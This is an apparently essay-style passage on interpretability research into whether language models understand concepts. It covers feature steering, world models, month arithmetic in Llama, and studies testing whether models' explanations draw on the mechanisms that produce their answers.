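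The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described the bridge as its own physical form. As with Llama's circles, this result is weak evidence of how much the feature matters in ordinary use, because the setting was so extreme.

Kumar and colleagues cite the Othello model, which learned only from lists of moves but still predicted legal moves in games whose openings were absent from its training data. When researchers changed the colour of a disc in the model's internal record of the board, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Towards the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this record, possibly because simpler rules were enough.

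In the third example, researchers trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. After grokking, it used rotations around circles to solve nearly all the problems it had not seen. Llama might have used this method for problems about months, but it didn't. By this standard, Llama's adding mechanism is reasonable evidence of principled understanding of addition. The evidence that Llama understands months as a cycle is weaker, since most of its errors within a single cycle occurred when it had to go past December.

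Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models unify knowledge at all three tiers but also run a "motley mix" of other mechanisms in parallel. For example, to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude uses one path that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball. Researchers have also found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises sound absurd, as in "All apples are vegetations."

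Beckmann and Queloz therefore think that models can understand things without deserving the trust we give to people who understand them. People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can override them and look for simpler explanations. This may only be a difference of degree, since people are also more likely to reject a valid argument when its conclusion sounds wrong. Still, finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the mechanism will determine the model's next answer. A model could also have both shared representations and the fractured ones that Kumar and colleagues suspect.

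### Whether explanations use the shared mechanism

These studies show that models reuse mechanisms to produce answers. Internal understanding, in the sense used here, also requires their explanations to draw on those mechanisms. Suppose Llama explained its answer to "What month is six months after August?" by saying that August is month 8, that 8 + 6 is 14, and that 14 − 12 is 2. The first two steps would match what researchers found inside it, but it could also have learned that explanation from people, as Haiku probably learned to describe carrying the 1. Nobody appears to have tested whether Llama's explanation would come from the mechanism or from what it learned from people.

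In the closest test, *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) asked models two-step questions like the one about Dallas, then had them explain their answers. If the question was which country the director of *Persona* came from, a good explanation would name Ingmar Bergman. The researchers then used another method to translate the model's activations into words and checked whether the name in the explanation had been present while the model was answering. The table shows the results for questions the models answered correctly.

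| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation named the right intermediate step | Activations contained the step named in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 51.1% |

The explanations therefore often matched something that was present when the model answered, and in the Gemma family the match improved with size. But a match does not show that the model used the step. Models tend to recall facts about a subject as soon as they read its name, so Bergman could appear in the activations for *Persona* even if the model linked the film directly to Sweden. The translation can also fail, so a missing match does not show that the step was absent. Among wrong answers, the match rate was still 60.2% for Gemma 2 27B, and for Gemma 2 2B it was 57.6%,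 higher than among right answers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides indirect evidence from behaviour. It compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by other strong models, for example by swapping those from Claude and GPT-5.2. In all five model families, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, which the paper attributes to the model's privileged access to its own reasoning. Explanations and answers that draw on the same internal structure could produce this result, but so could two separate mechanisms that had learned similar preferences.

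*What Would Falsify It?* tested the connection inside models but mostly failed to establish it, and the test used a planted expert's opinion rather than a reusable skill. The single positive result is hard to interpret because changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. The explanation may have depended only on that agreement.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could switch off Llama's 28 neurons and ask the model to explain, with numbers, how to find the month six months after August. If it got 8 + 6 wrong in the explanation as well, its explanation and its answer would depend on the same adding mechanism. That would be good evidence of internal understanding of this kind of sum. It would not show that the explanation faithfully reported how the model had reached an earlier answer, because the model could redo the sum while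 writing.
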